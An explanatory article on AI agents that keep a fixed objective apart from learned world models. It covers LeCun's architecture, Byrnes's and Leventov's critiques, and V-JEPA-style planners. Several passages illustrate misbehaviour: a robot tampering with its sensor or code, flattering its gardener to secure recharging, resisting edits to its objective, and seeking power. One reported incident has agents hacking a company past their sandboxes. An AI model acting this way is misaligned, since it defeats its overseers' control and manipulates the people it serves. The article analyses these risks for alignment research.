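# AI designs that keep a fixed objective apart from a learned world model

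## The parts of the design: objective, world model, critic and policy

Any AI system that learns to act needs a measure of how well it is doing. In one family of designs, programmers write that measure in advance and training never alters it, while other parts of the system learn from experience how the world works and how to act in it. The hand-written part, called the objective module here, has several other names. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls it the intrinsic cost. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, calls it the steering subsystem. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a system learns from numerical rewards, it is the reward function.

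The world model is the learned part that predicts what will happen next. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, as LeCun points out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), but they usually wrote the models themselves. Learning the model while keeping the objective fixed is newer. The hard question is whether the objective keeps its meaning and continues to control behavior as everything around it changes.

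The usual case for this arrangement starts from the brain. On Byrnes's theory, which an essay in Asterisk lays out for general readers, the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum produce little of use at birth and learn nearly everything, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold mostly hardwired rules about what is rewarding. Squirrels and humans have similar learning machinery but different rules, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other. The essay acknowledges that the details are far from validated, and that even the hardwired circuits change a little over a lifetime. An engineered version could keep its rules more strictly fixed, and advocates hope this would give it goals that learning cannot erode and that people can inspect and replace. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Byrnes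 (2026), in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, describes a "reward function slot" in the source code of a future brain-like system, which programmers could fill with whatever they like. A page of code in that slot would be much easier to check than a preference spread across millions of trained weights, though Byrnes adds that nobody yet knows what the page should contain.

### A greenhouse robot

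A hypothetical small robot that waters plants has wheels, a hose, a camera, a soil-moisture probe and a battery gauge. Every few seconds, its software has to pick an action.

First, a learned network called the encoder turns the camera image and sensor readings into a list of, say, 512 numbers, called the latent state. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the numbers represent.

The world model takes a latent state and a candidate action and predicts the next latent state (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Because the prediction has the same form as the input state, the software can feed it back in and simulate many steps without carrying out any of the actions.

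The objective module is a dozen lines of ordinary code. It gives +5 when a dry bed reaches its target moisture, −1 for every step, and −20 if the battery runs flat. LeCun and most control engineers instead minimize a cost, which is the same quantity with the sign flipped.

A score for one moment is a poor guide to whether good results will follow, so the robot also has a critic, a learned estimate of the total score still to come from a given state. (Reinforcement-learning papers call it a value function.) Two other parts choose actions. A planner compares the predicted results of different action sequences before the robot moves. A policy is a learned network that maps a latent state to an action in a single pass, without comparing alternatives. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for research on such systems, distinguishes the two by when optimization happens. Training optimizes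 a policy over many past trajectories, whereas a planner solves a short version of the problem each time it has to act.

What all this machinery is supposed to maximize is the return, a discounted sum of rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the objective module's score at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 percent of its weight, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10 instead of infinity. Since the world is only partly predictable, the formal target is the expected value of $G$, its average over possible outcomes.

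### One planning step

Nobody can roll a world model forward forever, and its errors pile up if anyone tries. So the planner looks a few steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards, and lets the critic stand in for the rest. With two steps of lookahead, a plan's score is

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \gamma^2 \hat V(z_2)$$

where the hats mark predictions, $z_2$ is the imagined latent state after two steps, and $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate of the return from there on.

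Suppose the battery is low and two dry beds are within reach. Plan A waters both beds, which earns +5 − 1 = 4 at each step but leaves the robot far from its charger with a nearly flat battery. Plan B drives to the charger, which earns −1 at each of two steps but leaves the robot with a full battery and both beds still to water.

| Plan | First reward | Second reward | Critic's estimate at the end | Total with γ = 0.9 |
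|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: water now | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 + 3.6 + 0.81 = 8.41 |
| B: recharge first | −1 | −1 | 13 | −1 − 0.9 + 10.53 = 8.63 |

Plan B scores slightly better. The robot carries out only the plan's first action, takes a new camera image, and plans again from there. Engineers call this model-predictive control. Its main advantage is that a mistake about step two need not matter, because the robot reconsiders that step before taking it.

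On predicted rewards alone, Plan A leads by 7.6 to −1.9. Plan B wins only because of the critic. If the critic's estimate for the charged-up state fell from 13 to 12, Plan A would win by half a point. An error of less than a tenth in this learned estimate would therefore change the robot's choice, even with the same objective module.

Working systems use the same calculation on a larger scale. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) tested one learning algorithm, with the same settings, on 104 simulated control tasks, including humanoid locomotion and picking up objects. The same algorithm also trained a single agent to perform 80 tasks. Its planner draws many action sequences from a bell curve, scores each by its discounted predicted rewards plus a critic's estimate for the final state, and shifts the curve toward the sequences that scored well. It repeats this a set number of times before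 the agent executes one action. The policy supplies some of the candidate sequences, which speeds up the search. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) and *DPMPC* (2026) still score plans by predicted rewards plus a critic's final estimate.

### What learning changes

In the greenhouse example, the system predicted rewards by running the hand-written code on imagined states. TD-MPC2 has no such code. It receives rewards from its environment only as numbers, and trains another network, a reward head, to predict them. According to Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, one difference between LeCun's proposal and reinforcement learning is that the proposal's cost function is known, so the system can compute the cost of an imagined action without taking it.

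Suppose the robot waters a bed and collects a real reward of 4. In an agent built like TD-MPC2, that one event adjusts almost everything. The encoder and world model shift so that the predicted next latent state lies closer to the one the encoder produces from the next camera image. The reward head shifts toward 4. For the critic, the training target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of wherever the robot has ended up:

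$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \hat V(z')$$

If the critic's estimate for the new state $z'$ is 6, the target is 4 + 5.4 = 9.4, and an old estimate of 8 moves up a little. More than half of that target comes from the critic's own earlier estimate. Over many steps, real rewards spread backward through these estimates, but at any moment the critic reflects both real rewards and errors carried over from earlier estimates. Hansen and colleagues train five critics and build each target from the smaller of the estimates from two picked at random, to guard against bias in these targets.

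Training pushes the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The objective module influences the policy only indirectly, through the scores that train the critic.

Learning does not alter the other two parts, the planner and the objective module. The planner is a search procedure that stays as its programmers wrote it, although its choices change because nearly every number it adds up comes from a learned component. The objective module also stays fixed, often because current robot-control work places it outside the agent altogether. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes an agent in which the encoder, the dynamics model, the reward model, the critics and the policy all learn, and the true reward appears only in the definition of the task. So "fixed objective, learned world model" fairly describes a great many agents, including some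 in which no fixed code ever scores a plan.

### What the objective module reads

The greenhouse code awards 5 points when a bed reaches its target moisture. Something has to supply that fact.

The simplest inputs to the objective are raw sensor readings. Readings from a moisture probe, a voltmeter or a motor-current sensor don't need a learned model to interpret them, and 11 volts means the same thing in the third year as on the first day, provided the voltmeter works. But no instrument measures whether a seedling is healthy or the gardener is in pain. The planner also has to score predicted moments, and each of these is a list of 512 numbers that doesn't include a voltmeter reading. TD-MPC2 never converts its predictions back into observations. An objective module that reads sensors can therefore score the past unaided, but to score a plan it needs a learned component, either a reward head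 or a decoder that reconstructs the readings.

An objective module that reads the latent state avoids the go-between, since real and imagined states come in the same format. LeCun's intrinsic cost takes its input this way. So does the planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which encodes the goal as a latent state and applies a cost to the final latent state that the world model predicts for each plan. The objective can also use distinctions the encoder has learned, such as the difference between healthy and wilting leaves. But someone has to find where in the 512 numbers that difference is encoded, and a programmer who writes the module before training starts cannot know this. The programmer can instead train a separate detector for "healthy leaf" and freeze it, but the objective module then contains a learned part.

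The score can also be computed outside the agent, as when the rules of chess determine who has won or the gardener presses a button marked "good". The agent receives only the score, not the function that produced it, so it has to use a learned imitation of that function to score imagined futures. Game rules are exact, but the score comes late. As LeCun and Manyika discuss, a player has to finish the game before finding out whether the moves were any good, and much of reinforcement learning consists of passing that result back to the individual moves. A gardener with a button can respond to things that nobody managed to write down, but the resulting score also depends on the gardener's mood and leaves out anything the gardener didn't see.

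### Three senses of "fixed"

People who call an objective fixed may mean that gradient descent does not train it. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce an error, and a programmer can easily keep it from changing the objective module by leaving the module off the list of things to update. Gradients may still pass through the module. LeCun's intrinsic cost is differentiable, so software can work out how a slight change of action would change the cost, then improve the action without changing the module.

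A stronger claim is that the agent's own actions cannot interfere with the objective. Protecting the objective from gradient descent does not ensure this. The greenhouse robot could raise its score by spraying its moisture probe directly and leaving the bed dry, without any change to the code. A robot with access to its own files might change the code itself. Reinforcement-learning theory treats the reward computation as outside the agent by convention, so the problem does not arise in theory, but in a real greenhouse the robot can physically affect the probe, the wiring and the computer.

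In his paper, LeCun says the intrinsic cost should be safe from both learning and "external modifications." Read literally, this conflicts with the hope of swapping goals, since the people who would swap them are also external. Byrnes sees a problem even if designers leave the objective open to editing. Today's developers train an agent, watch it misbehave, turn it off, edit the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this loop to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the coming edit as an obstacle to its goal, leaving developers unable to reach the objective even though it is still there in the source code.

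The third sense, constancy of meaning, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the objective module contains the term $5 z_{17}$, because after the first month of training the seventeenth number in the latent state happened to track how green the leaves were. A year of further training changes the encoder, and $z_{17}$ now tracks the brightness of the lamps. The module now rewards bright lamps, even though gradient descent never updated it and the robot never tampered with it. TD-MPC2 has some protection against this because its reward head trains with the encoder and can readjust when the latent state shifts, which a fixed module can't do. Freezing the encoder would keep the meaning of $z_{17}$ constant, but the robot's latent state could then never represent a kind of plant disease that the robot had not met in the first month.

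Reading raw sensors does not fully avoid the problem either. If the gardener moves the seedlings into water trays, the probe still measures soil moisture accurately, but nothing is growing in that soil.

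## LeCun's architecture with an immutable intrinsic cost

In his 2022 position paper, which contains no experiments, LeCun proposes combining mostly existing ideas into an agent that learns about the world largely by observing it and whose motives come from an immutable module instead of a trainer's rewards. This module supplies only some of the terms in the cost that the agent minimizes, and learned parts supply the rest.

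### Six modules and one planning cycle

The agent has six modules. Two are the world model and the perception module, which is LeCun's name for the encoder. The cost module contains the intrinsic cost and the critic, and the actor contains the planner and the policy. A short-term memory stores past and imagined states with their costs. The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, for instance by making the perception module pick out screws in a cluttered drawer.

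Suppose the greenhouse robot is built this way and has to cross a wet floor to reach a dry bed. The perception module encodes the camera image as a state, and the cost module scores that state. The actor then proposes a sequence of actions, say driving straight ahead at full speed for three steps. The world model predicts the state after each step, and in the third the robot has skidded into a bench. The cost module scores all three predicted states, and the plan's total is

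$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$$

where $s[t]$ is the predicted state at step $t$ and $C$ is its cost, which LeCun also calls energy or discomfort. If the three costs are 1, 2 and 11, the total is 14.

LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, including the intrinsic cost, so the software can trace the cost of 11 back to the speed at step one and reduce that speed a little. After several rounds of this, the plan is a slow curve around the puddle with a total cost of 5, and further changes don't lower it. The robot carries out the first action and plans again, and the memory stores the states and their costs. Gradients work badly where a small change of action makes the cost jump, as it can in a collision. In those cases, LeCun would use a search method such as tree search.

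LeCun calls this cycle Mode 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", or slow thinking. In Mode 1, the policy acts without the world model or the cost module. The agent needs Mode 1 because it has only one world model and can plan for only one task at a time. He would train the policy to copy the planner's choices, so that practiced skills no longer need planning.

### What the planner minimizes

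The cost of a state is a weighted sum:

$$C(s) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s)}_{\text{intrinsic cost}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s)}_{\text{trainable critic}}$$

Each $IC_i$ is a hardwired drive, such as avoiding heat, and each $TC_j$ is a learned network. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. Only the $IC_i$ in this equation are immutable.

The critic learns from the short-term memory. Whenever the intrinsic cost module scores a state, it stores the time, the state and the score. Later, the critic retrieves a state from time $\tau$ along with the intrinsic cost recorded a little afterward, at time $\tau + \delta$, and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error

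$$\left( IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \right)^2$$

Suppose the robot reached a puddle at no immediate cost, and five seconds later its wheel motor overloaded at a cost of 6. If the critic had predicted a cost of 1 for the puddle state, the squared error is 25, and training moves the prediction up toward 6. After enough such episodes, the critic assigns a high cost to puddles before anything has gone wrong. LeCun mentions more elaborate critics that predict a discounted sum of future costs. The stored states can also be imaginary ones from planning, so a mistake in the world model can train the critic to predict costs that would never occur, or to miss costs that would.

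Taken literally, the two formulas count some costs more than once. For example, a collision at step three is added to the total as an intrinsic cost, but the critic's estimates for steps one and two may already include it. The planner described earlier used the critic only for the plan's final state. Adding the critic's estimate at every step gives the learned part of the cost more influence.

The critic also supplies learned costs for subgoals. LeCun's example is a network trained to measure how far the world is from a state in which a nut is set on a screw. He also suggests that an agent could watch expert teachers, infer their objective, and add it as a new part of the critic. The planner adds these learned costs to the hardwired ones and minimizes the total. An error in a learned cost can therefore redirect the agent even if the hardwired costs stay the same.

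The configurator can also weaken the hardwired terms. Suppose overheating adds 10 points to the intrinsic cost at a weight of 1. The system will then choose a plan that burns out the pump only if the plan is more than 10 points better on everything else. At a weight of 0.1 that threshold falls to 1 point, and at a weight of zero the drive has no effect. LeCun would let the configurator reshape the critic freely but restrict it to simple reweighting of the intrinsic cost, because more complex adjustments could make the basic drives hard to control, including "cost terms that implement safety guardrails". Simple reweighting can still switch a guardrail off, and although a designer could set a minimum weight for each safety term, LeCun does not propose one. He describes the configurator as the most mysterious part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

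LeCun argues for immutability in a single sentence, warning of "behavioral collapse" as well as drift. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Everything in the agent works to lower the cost. If training could also lower it by changing the intrinsic cost, the simplest solution would be to make that cost zero for every state, and a robot with no discomfort would have no reason to do anything. Slower changes could be harder to notice. Training could lower the cost by weakening drives a little at a time, and the drives that most often raised the cost, perhaps including the safety ones, would fade first.

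Freezing the intrinsic cost module prevents training from lowering the cost by changing the module itself. Training could still lower the cost by changing the module's input, which comes from a perception module that keeps learning. LeCun writes that gradients of the cost can flow back through perception for "planning, reasoning, and learning". If those gradients were used to train perception, the robot could lower its cost by learning to represent a hot motor as a cool one. Training perception only to support accurate predictions would remove that incentive.

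### The suggested drives and the guardrails

LeCun says the intrinsic cost determines the nature of the agent's behavior and compares it to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion. He argues that designing an objective is much simpler than programming every behavior, and more robust, because the agent can find new ways to satisfy the objective when conditions change. He lists candidate drives but gives no formula for any of them. The last column of this table shows where a robot could plausibly get each reading.

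| Drive | What changes the cost | Possible source of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Force overloads and electrical, chemical or thermal danger raise it | Sensors |
| Hunger | Low energy reserves raise it | Battery gauge |
| Curiosity | New situations lower it | Errors in the world model's predictions |
| Agency | Having an observable effect on the world lowers it | Predictions with and without the action |
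| Company and praise | Being with people and hearing praise lower it | A learned detector |
| Empathy | Human joy lowers it and human pain raises it | A learned detector |

A cost term for low battery takes one line of code, but the drives that are supposed to protect people depend on recognizing joy, pain and sincere praise, and nobody knows how to hardwire that. The paper also suggests a high cost for wielding dangerous tools, which would be useful around young children but would hinder a robot in a workshop, where the work requires such tools.

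In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) calls the design "objective-driven AI". In talks since then, he calls the safety terms "guardrail objectives". A task objective measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, while the guardrail objectives are fixed terms that penalize dangerous outcomes whatever the task is. The agent is supposed to look for actions that satisfy both. The appeal is that the guardrails apply each time the agent plans, whereas a chatbot's good behavior depends on what it learned in training.

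How reliably a guardrail prevents an action depends on whether the planner treats it as a cost or a hard constraint. Suppose that speeding past the gardener would save the robot 15 points of task cost, and that a guardrail adds 10 points for moving fast near a person. The planner will choose to speed. Doubling the guardrail's weight to 20 points prevents this, but not in a task where speeding saves 25. With a hard constraint, the planner rejects every plan that is predicted to break the rule, however much the plan would save. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as one source of discomfort, alongside damage to the agent, which makes it a cost that other terms can outweigh. More recently, the startup directory NeuronFeed describes the agents envisioned by LeCun's new company as planning actions "subject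 to safety guardrails", which sounds more like a hard constraint. Both versions rely on the world model's predictions, so neither would stop the robot from speeding if the model wrongly predicted that the gardener would step aside.

### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (May 2023), Byrnes accepts most of LeCun's architecture. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how an advanced AI would work, and he thinks the design could possibly lead to a controllable and kind one. But he argues that this depends on what the intrinsic cost contains, and that the contents LeCun suggests would probably produce the opposite.

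Byrnes starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. An AI that wants to keep its battery charged or avoid pain has a reason to worry that people might not recharge it, or might hurt it or fail to protect it. A curious AI might find that people don't give it enough interesting things to do. In each case, gaining control over its situation would help the AI. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying alive, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and can't do so if it's dead.

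The greenhouse robot's cost function can produce this effect without any term for power. Say a flat battery costs 100, and the robot predicts a 20 percent chance that the gardener will forget to charge it. Waiting has an expected cost of 20. Unplugging a lamp and using the socket costs 5 in time and effort, so the robot unplugs the lamp. The programmers respond with a penalty of 20 for unauthorized charging, which raises the cost of that plan to 25. But the robot could also flatter the gardener, at a cost of 2, and cut the risk of being forgotten to 5 percent. That plan has an expected cost of 7, and it wins. (Sweet-talking people into a recharge is Byrnes's own example.)

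The calculation gives this result only if the robot can predict what the gardener will do and knows how flattery works. A planner that looks three steps ahead across a wet floor will never find the plan. The argument is about much more capable systems, but LeCun's paper is meant to lead to such systems, and its whole research program is aimed at better world models.

Byrnes argues that leaving out these three drives would not solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for the AI to learn well enough to be useful, and useful goals cause the same trouble. An AI that wants to design a better solar cell, for example, also does better with more resources and fewer interruptions. Byrnes also responds to the objection that many people are pleasant colleagues even though they have hunger, pain and curiosity. He says people also have innate drives toward kindness, friendship and following norms.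 His counterexample is sociopaths, who also get hungry and curious but do not become kind when others treat them well.

The social terms therefore have to make the AI care about people, but the paper covers them in a few sentence fragments. Byrnes had to guess how they would be implemented. He imagines a frozen classifier that people have trained to score video for things like joy and praise, and an AI that gets the highest scores by keeping people on a morphine drip. He notes that LeCun may have had something else in mind.

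The criticism also applies to the critic, which learns from costs the agent has already experienced but must judge plans unlike anything in that experience. The planner makes this problem worse because it compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of one strange plan in ten thousand, a thorough search will tend to find that plan and choose it. This problem would remain even if the social terms were perfect.

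Byrnes rejects the natural defense of the paper, that every module in it is only a sketch. He compares the proposal to a plan for bioengineering a new intelligent species that has only a few vague lines on whether the species will care about people. He thinks the rest of such a program should stop until someone has answered that question.

Byrnes argues from how planners work and offers no experiment with an agent of this kind. Readers can check his claim that the social terms are missing by reading the paper. His prediction that the resulting AI would seek power is less certain, because it depends on how the drives balance out. He points to ordinary people as a case where selfish and social drives coexist, with mixed results.

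### Leventov's altruism controller

Roman Leventov, who also writes about AI alignment, replied with a modification in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). H-JEPA, the hierarchical joint embedding predictive architecture, is the world model in LeCun's paper. It predicts latent states at several levels of detail. The lowest level might predict the next movement of an arm, and a higher one might predict the course of a day.

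Leventov proposes an "altruism controller", a module that keeps statistics on how much of the cost in the agent's plans comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones such as energy, resources and curiosity. It keeps these statistics separately for each level of planning and each kind of situation, and the normal balance differs between levels. When a household robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, saving power and finding the knife should dominate. When it plans its day, whether people will be happy in the evening should matter more than whether the battery will be full.

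The controller intervenes when a situation is entirely new or when instrumental terms have an unusually large influence on a plan. It can make the agent redo its reasoning at a higher level, or have the configurator adjust the actor so that its plans might be more social. In the flattery example, the controller might detect that a plan involving a long conversation with the gardener scored better than the alternatives almost entirely because of the battery term.

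Leventov also disputes the premise that mixed motives are a defect. He points out that people are torn between selfish and social motives all the time, and that a perfectly obedient robot with the wrong owner could be dangerous.

Leventov concedes, however, that the controller could fail unexpectedly or the robot could tamper with it. If the robot can tamper with itself, he writes, "all bets are off", because it could then also alter the supposedly immutable intrinsic cost. He agrees with critics of LeCun that this problem is unsolved, but treats it as separate from the one Byrnes raised. He also accepts that the modified design would not be provably safe, and adds that the same is true of nearly every other approach to alignment, including training on human feedback.

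The controller also measures how much the social terms contribute to a plan but cannot detect whether those terms measure anything good. The morphine plan gets almost all of its appeal from social terms, so the controller would pass it as exceptionally altruistic. The proposal helps balance selfish and social drives, provided that someone has already written social drives that work.

Leventov suggests addressing errors in the social terms themselves by adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan reflects good ethics, science and reasoning. He calls this "much easier said than done" because people disagree about all three, and he is unsure whether a network could learn them from labeled examples. One reader saw a bigger obstacle than the disagreement, replying that they would have no idea what code to write even if one person had the final word on what counts as good philosophy or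 physics.

### AMI Labs and LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun now has a startup to build these systems, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), based in Paris. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, where he had run AI research for 12 years. Fortune (2025) described the startup's aim as AI that understands physics, has a persistent memory and plans complex actions. In March 2026, when the company was less than three months old, it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the backers.

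AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) says the company is building world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. The company's mission statement, quoted in *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*, promises applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", including factories, robots and healthcare. Starting with the world model fits the 2022 paper, where LeCun called designing and training it the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the coming decades.

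LeCun also presents the world model as a safety feature. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he asked how anyone could make sure that a system would act safely if it couldn't predict the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Guardrails on predicted outcomes do depend on that ability, but it also makes the agent better at pursuing whatever its cost function contains. The greenhouse robot, for example, could work out that the gardener might forget to charge it, and what to do about that.

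LeCun still disagrees with his critics about the larger danger. He told Axios that fears of extinction were wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because of their effect on teenagers (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he compared doomsday security scenarios to the spam and scams that came with email, problems he said people had fixed.

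LeCun's most specific comments concern an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says he has "zero concerns" about this and other recent cases of rogue agents, and calls them "totally preventable". He blames poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents. LeCun therefore treats loss of control as an engineering problem with known kinds of solution, and thinks many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity well enough.

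He also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That is hard to reconcile with much confidence in fixed objectives. If agents can follow their instructions exactly and still break into another company's systems, the instructions omitted something important, and making them immutable would not have added it. A better sandbox might well have stopped these agents. But a sandbox leaves the objective unchanged, and if Byrnes is right about instrumental convergence, a sufficiently capable agent would have the same reason to get around the sandbox that the greenhouse robot had to unplug the lamp.

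## What planners built on learned world models minimize today

Researchers at Meta and New York University, often with LeCun as a co-author, have built working systems that include the encoder, world model and planner from his design but leave out the drives, critic and configurator. Instead of the intrinsic cost in LeCun's proposal, these systems minimize the distance between a predicted latent state and a goal, which the user supplies as a picture.

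### V-JEPA 2-AC, step by step

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot arm, in two stages. They first trained a video encoder of about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict the latent representation of the hidden parts from the rest. Then they froze the encoder.

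Next they trained a world model with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a tabletop robot arm. An action is seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open. The world model takes the current latent state, the arm's pose and an action, and predicts the latent state a quarter of a second later. The videos included both failures and successes, with no labels to tell them apart, so neither stage of training contained information about which outcomes were good.

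The objective enters only when someone wants a job done. The user provides a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in the gripper, and the encoder turns it into a goal state $z_g$. The planner then looks for the actions that minimize

$$E(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $P$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after $T$ actions, starting from arm pose $s$ and latent state $z$. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean that the software subtracts one state from the other number by number, drops any minus signs and adds up the results. Each state has 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000.

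The planner looks for a good action using the same kind of bell-curve search as TD-MPC2. It tries 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and plans again after every action. In the timed experiments, it looked one action ahead and took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card.

The team tested the system in two labs that do not appear in the training videos, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison, they also tested Octo, a policy that had learned by imitating robot demonstrations. These are the average success rates:

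| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Twenty trials are too few to take a five-point gap seriously, but most of these gaps are much larger. The pick-and-place figures, however, depend on people breaking the task into subgoals, a job that LeCun gives to the configurator. The user supplied three pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system pursued the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

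Moving a cup in eighteen steps, at 16 seconds per step, takes almost five minutes. That is slow, but the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

### A goal picture in place of drives

LeCun's drives would apply to every task the agent did. V-JEPA 2-AC has no such standing preferences, and a new goal photograph completely replaces the old one. Byrnes's argument about hunger and curiosity therefore does not apply to it, and a planner that looks one action ahead could not plan to get itself recharged in any case. His argument that useful goals also give an agent reasons to seek resources would still apply to a version that could plan days ahead.

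The programmers wrote the distance formula by hand, and even that choice affects behavior, though nobody chose either of the formulas below for its effect on how a robot handles objects such as cups. Suppose plan A ends one unit away from the goal in each of three numbers, and plan B ends two units away in only one number. V-JEPA 2-AC's distance is 3 for A and 2 for B, so it selects B. A squared distance, which other planners of this kind use, is 3 for A and 4 for B, so it favors A.

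The formula also scores only the last predicted state, whereas LeCun's total includes every step. If the greenhouse robot's goal were a photograph of a tidy potting bench, brushing against the gardener along the way would not affect the plan's score. The photograph does protect some things by accident, because a smashed pot on the bench would not match it. But a gardener standing in the frame would not match it either, so a plan that made the gardener leave would score better. V-JEPA 2-AC does limit each movement to about 13 centimeters, which the team chose because larger movements were rare in the training data.

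LeCun presents goal-directed planning as a form of control. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as telling Newsweek that users can give such models goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". The planner minimizes only a distance between two lists of numbers, and whether a shorter distance means progress on the user's task depends on the encoder.

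### What freezing the encoder buys

The meaning of the greenhouse robot's $z_{17}$ term changed because the encoder kept learning. With a frozen encoder, the same photograph always produces the same goal state, and the distance between the encodings of any two photographs stays fixed.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues had already built a planner this way in *DINO-WM* (2024). They kept DINOv2, an image encoder trained on internet pictures, frozen and trained only a world model on recorded movements in each of six simulated environments, including mazes and a robot hand pushing rope. The planner minimizes the squared distance to the goal's latent state and uses no rewards. They also tried planning with the gradient method LeCun favors, but sampling many candidate plans worked better in their experiments.

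*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the encoder and the world model together from scratch, then holds both fixed while the agent plans. Joint training risks collapse, in which the encoder turns every image into the same list of numbers. If the only aim is to predict the next latent state accurately, this is the easiest solution, because every prediction would be perfect. But the distance to every goal would also be zero, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second training term that spreads the latent states into a bell-shaped cloud.

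LeWorldModel's encoder reduces an image to 192 numbers, and a full plan takes under a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block to a target position, slightly worse at moving a cube with a robot arm, and worse at the simplest task, navigating between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the two-room data had too little variety for the encodings to spread out as the training method requires.

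### What freezing costs the agent

An agent with a frozen encoder cannot pursue a goal that depends on a difference the encoder does not record. The greenhouse robot had a similar problem, since it could never learn to represent a new plant disease. Maes and colleagues give this limitation as a drawback of borrowed encoders, and Assran and colleagues acknowledge that what their encoder records limits what their planner can do.

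A subtler problem is that distance in a general-purpose latent space tends to measure how alike two scenes look, which may have little to do with how hard it is to get from one to the other. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) shows this with a ball that has to roll to a target in a simulated room divided by a wall with one doorway. When the ball is just across the wall from the target, the picture looks very similar to the goal picture, but the ball still has to go all the way round through the doorway.

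The planner succeeded in 27 of 50 trials with a frozen encoder and the plain squared distance, but in only 6 of 25 when the ball started on the wrong side of the wall. In one example, the ball stayed in its starting room until time ran out, because the route to the doorway first made the score worse. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found the same misleading pattern when they computed the distances from actual images of the ball at each position, without the world model, so better predictions alone would not have fixed the problem. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar weakness with a simulated robot arm, where number-by-number distances gave poor guidance far from the goal even when computed from real observations.

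The planner minimized exactly what it was supposed to minimize, but the ball did not reach the target. This is a small, harmless counterexample to LeCun's "by construction" claim.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos fixed the problem by adding a learned part to the cost. They froze the encoder and the world model and trained a small network, the adapter, to transform latent states before the planner compares them. They trained it mainly on successful runs, assuming that later images in a run are usually closer to success than earlier ones. Training started with the ball near the target, where the plain distance already worked, and gradually moved it farther away. Success rose to 49 of 50, and to 24 of 25 from the wrong side of the wall. In a second maze it rose from 82 to 96 percent.

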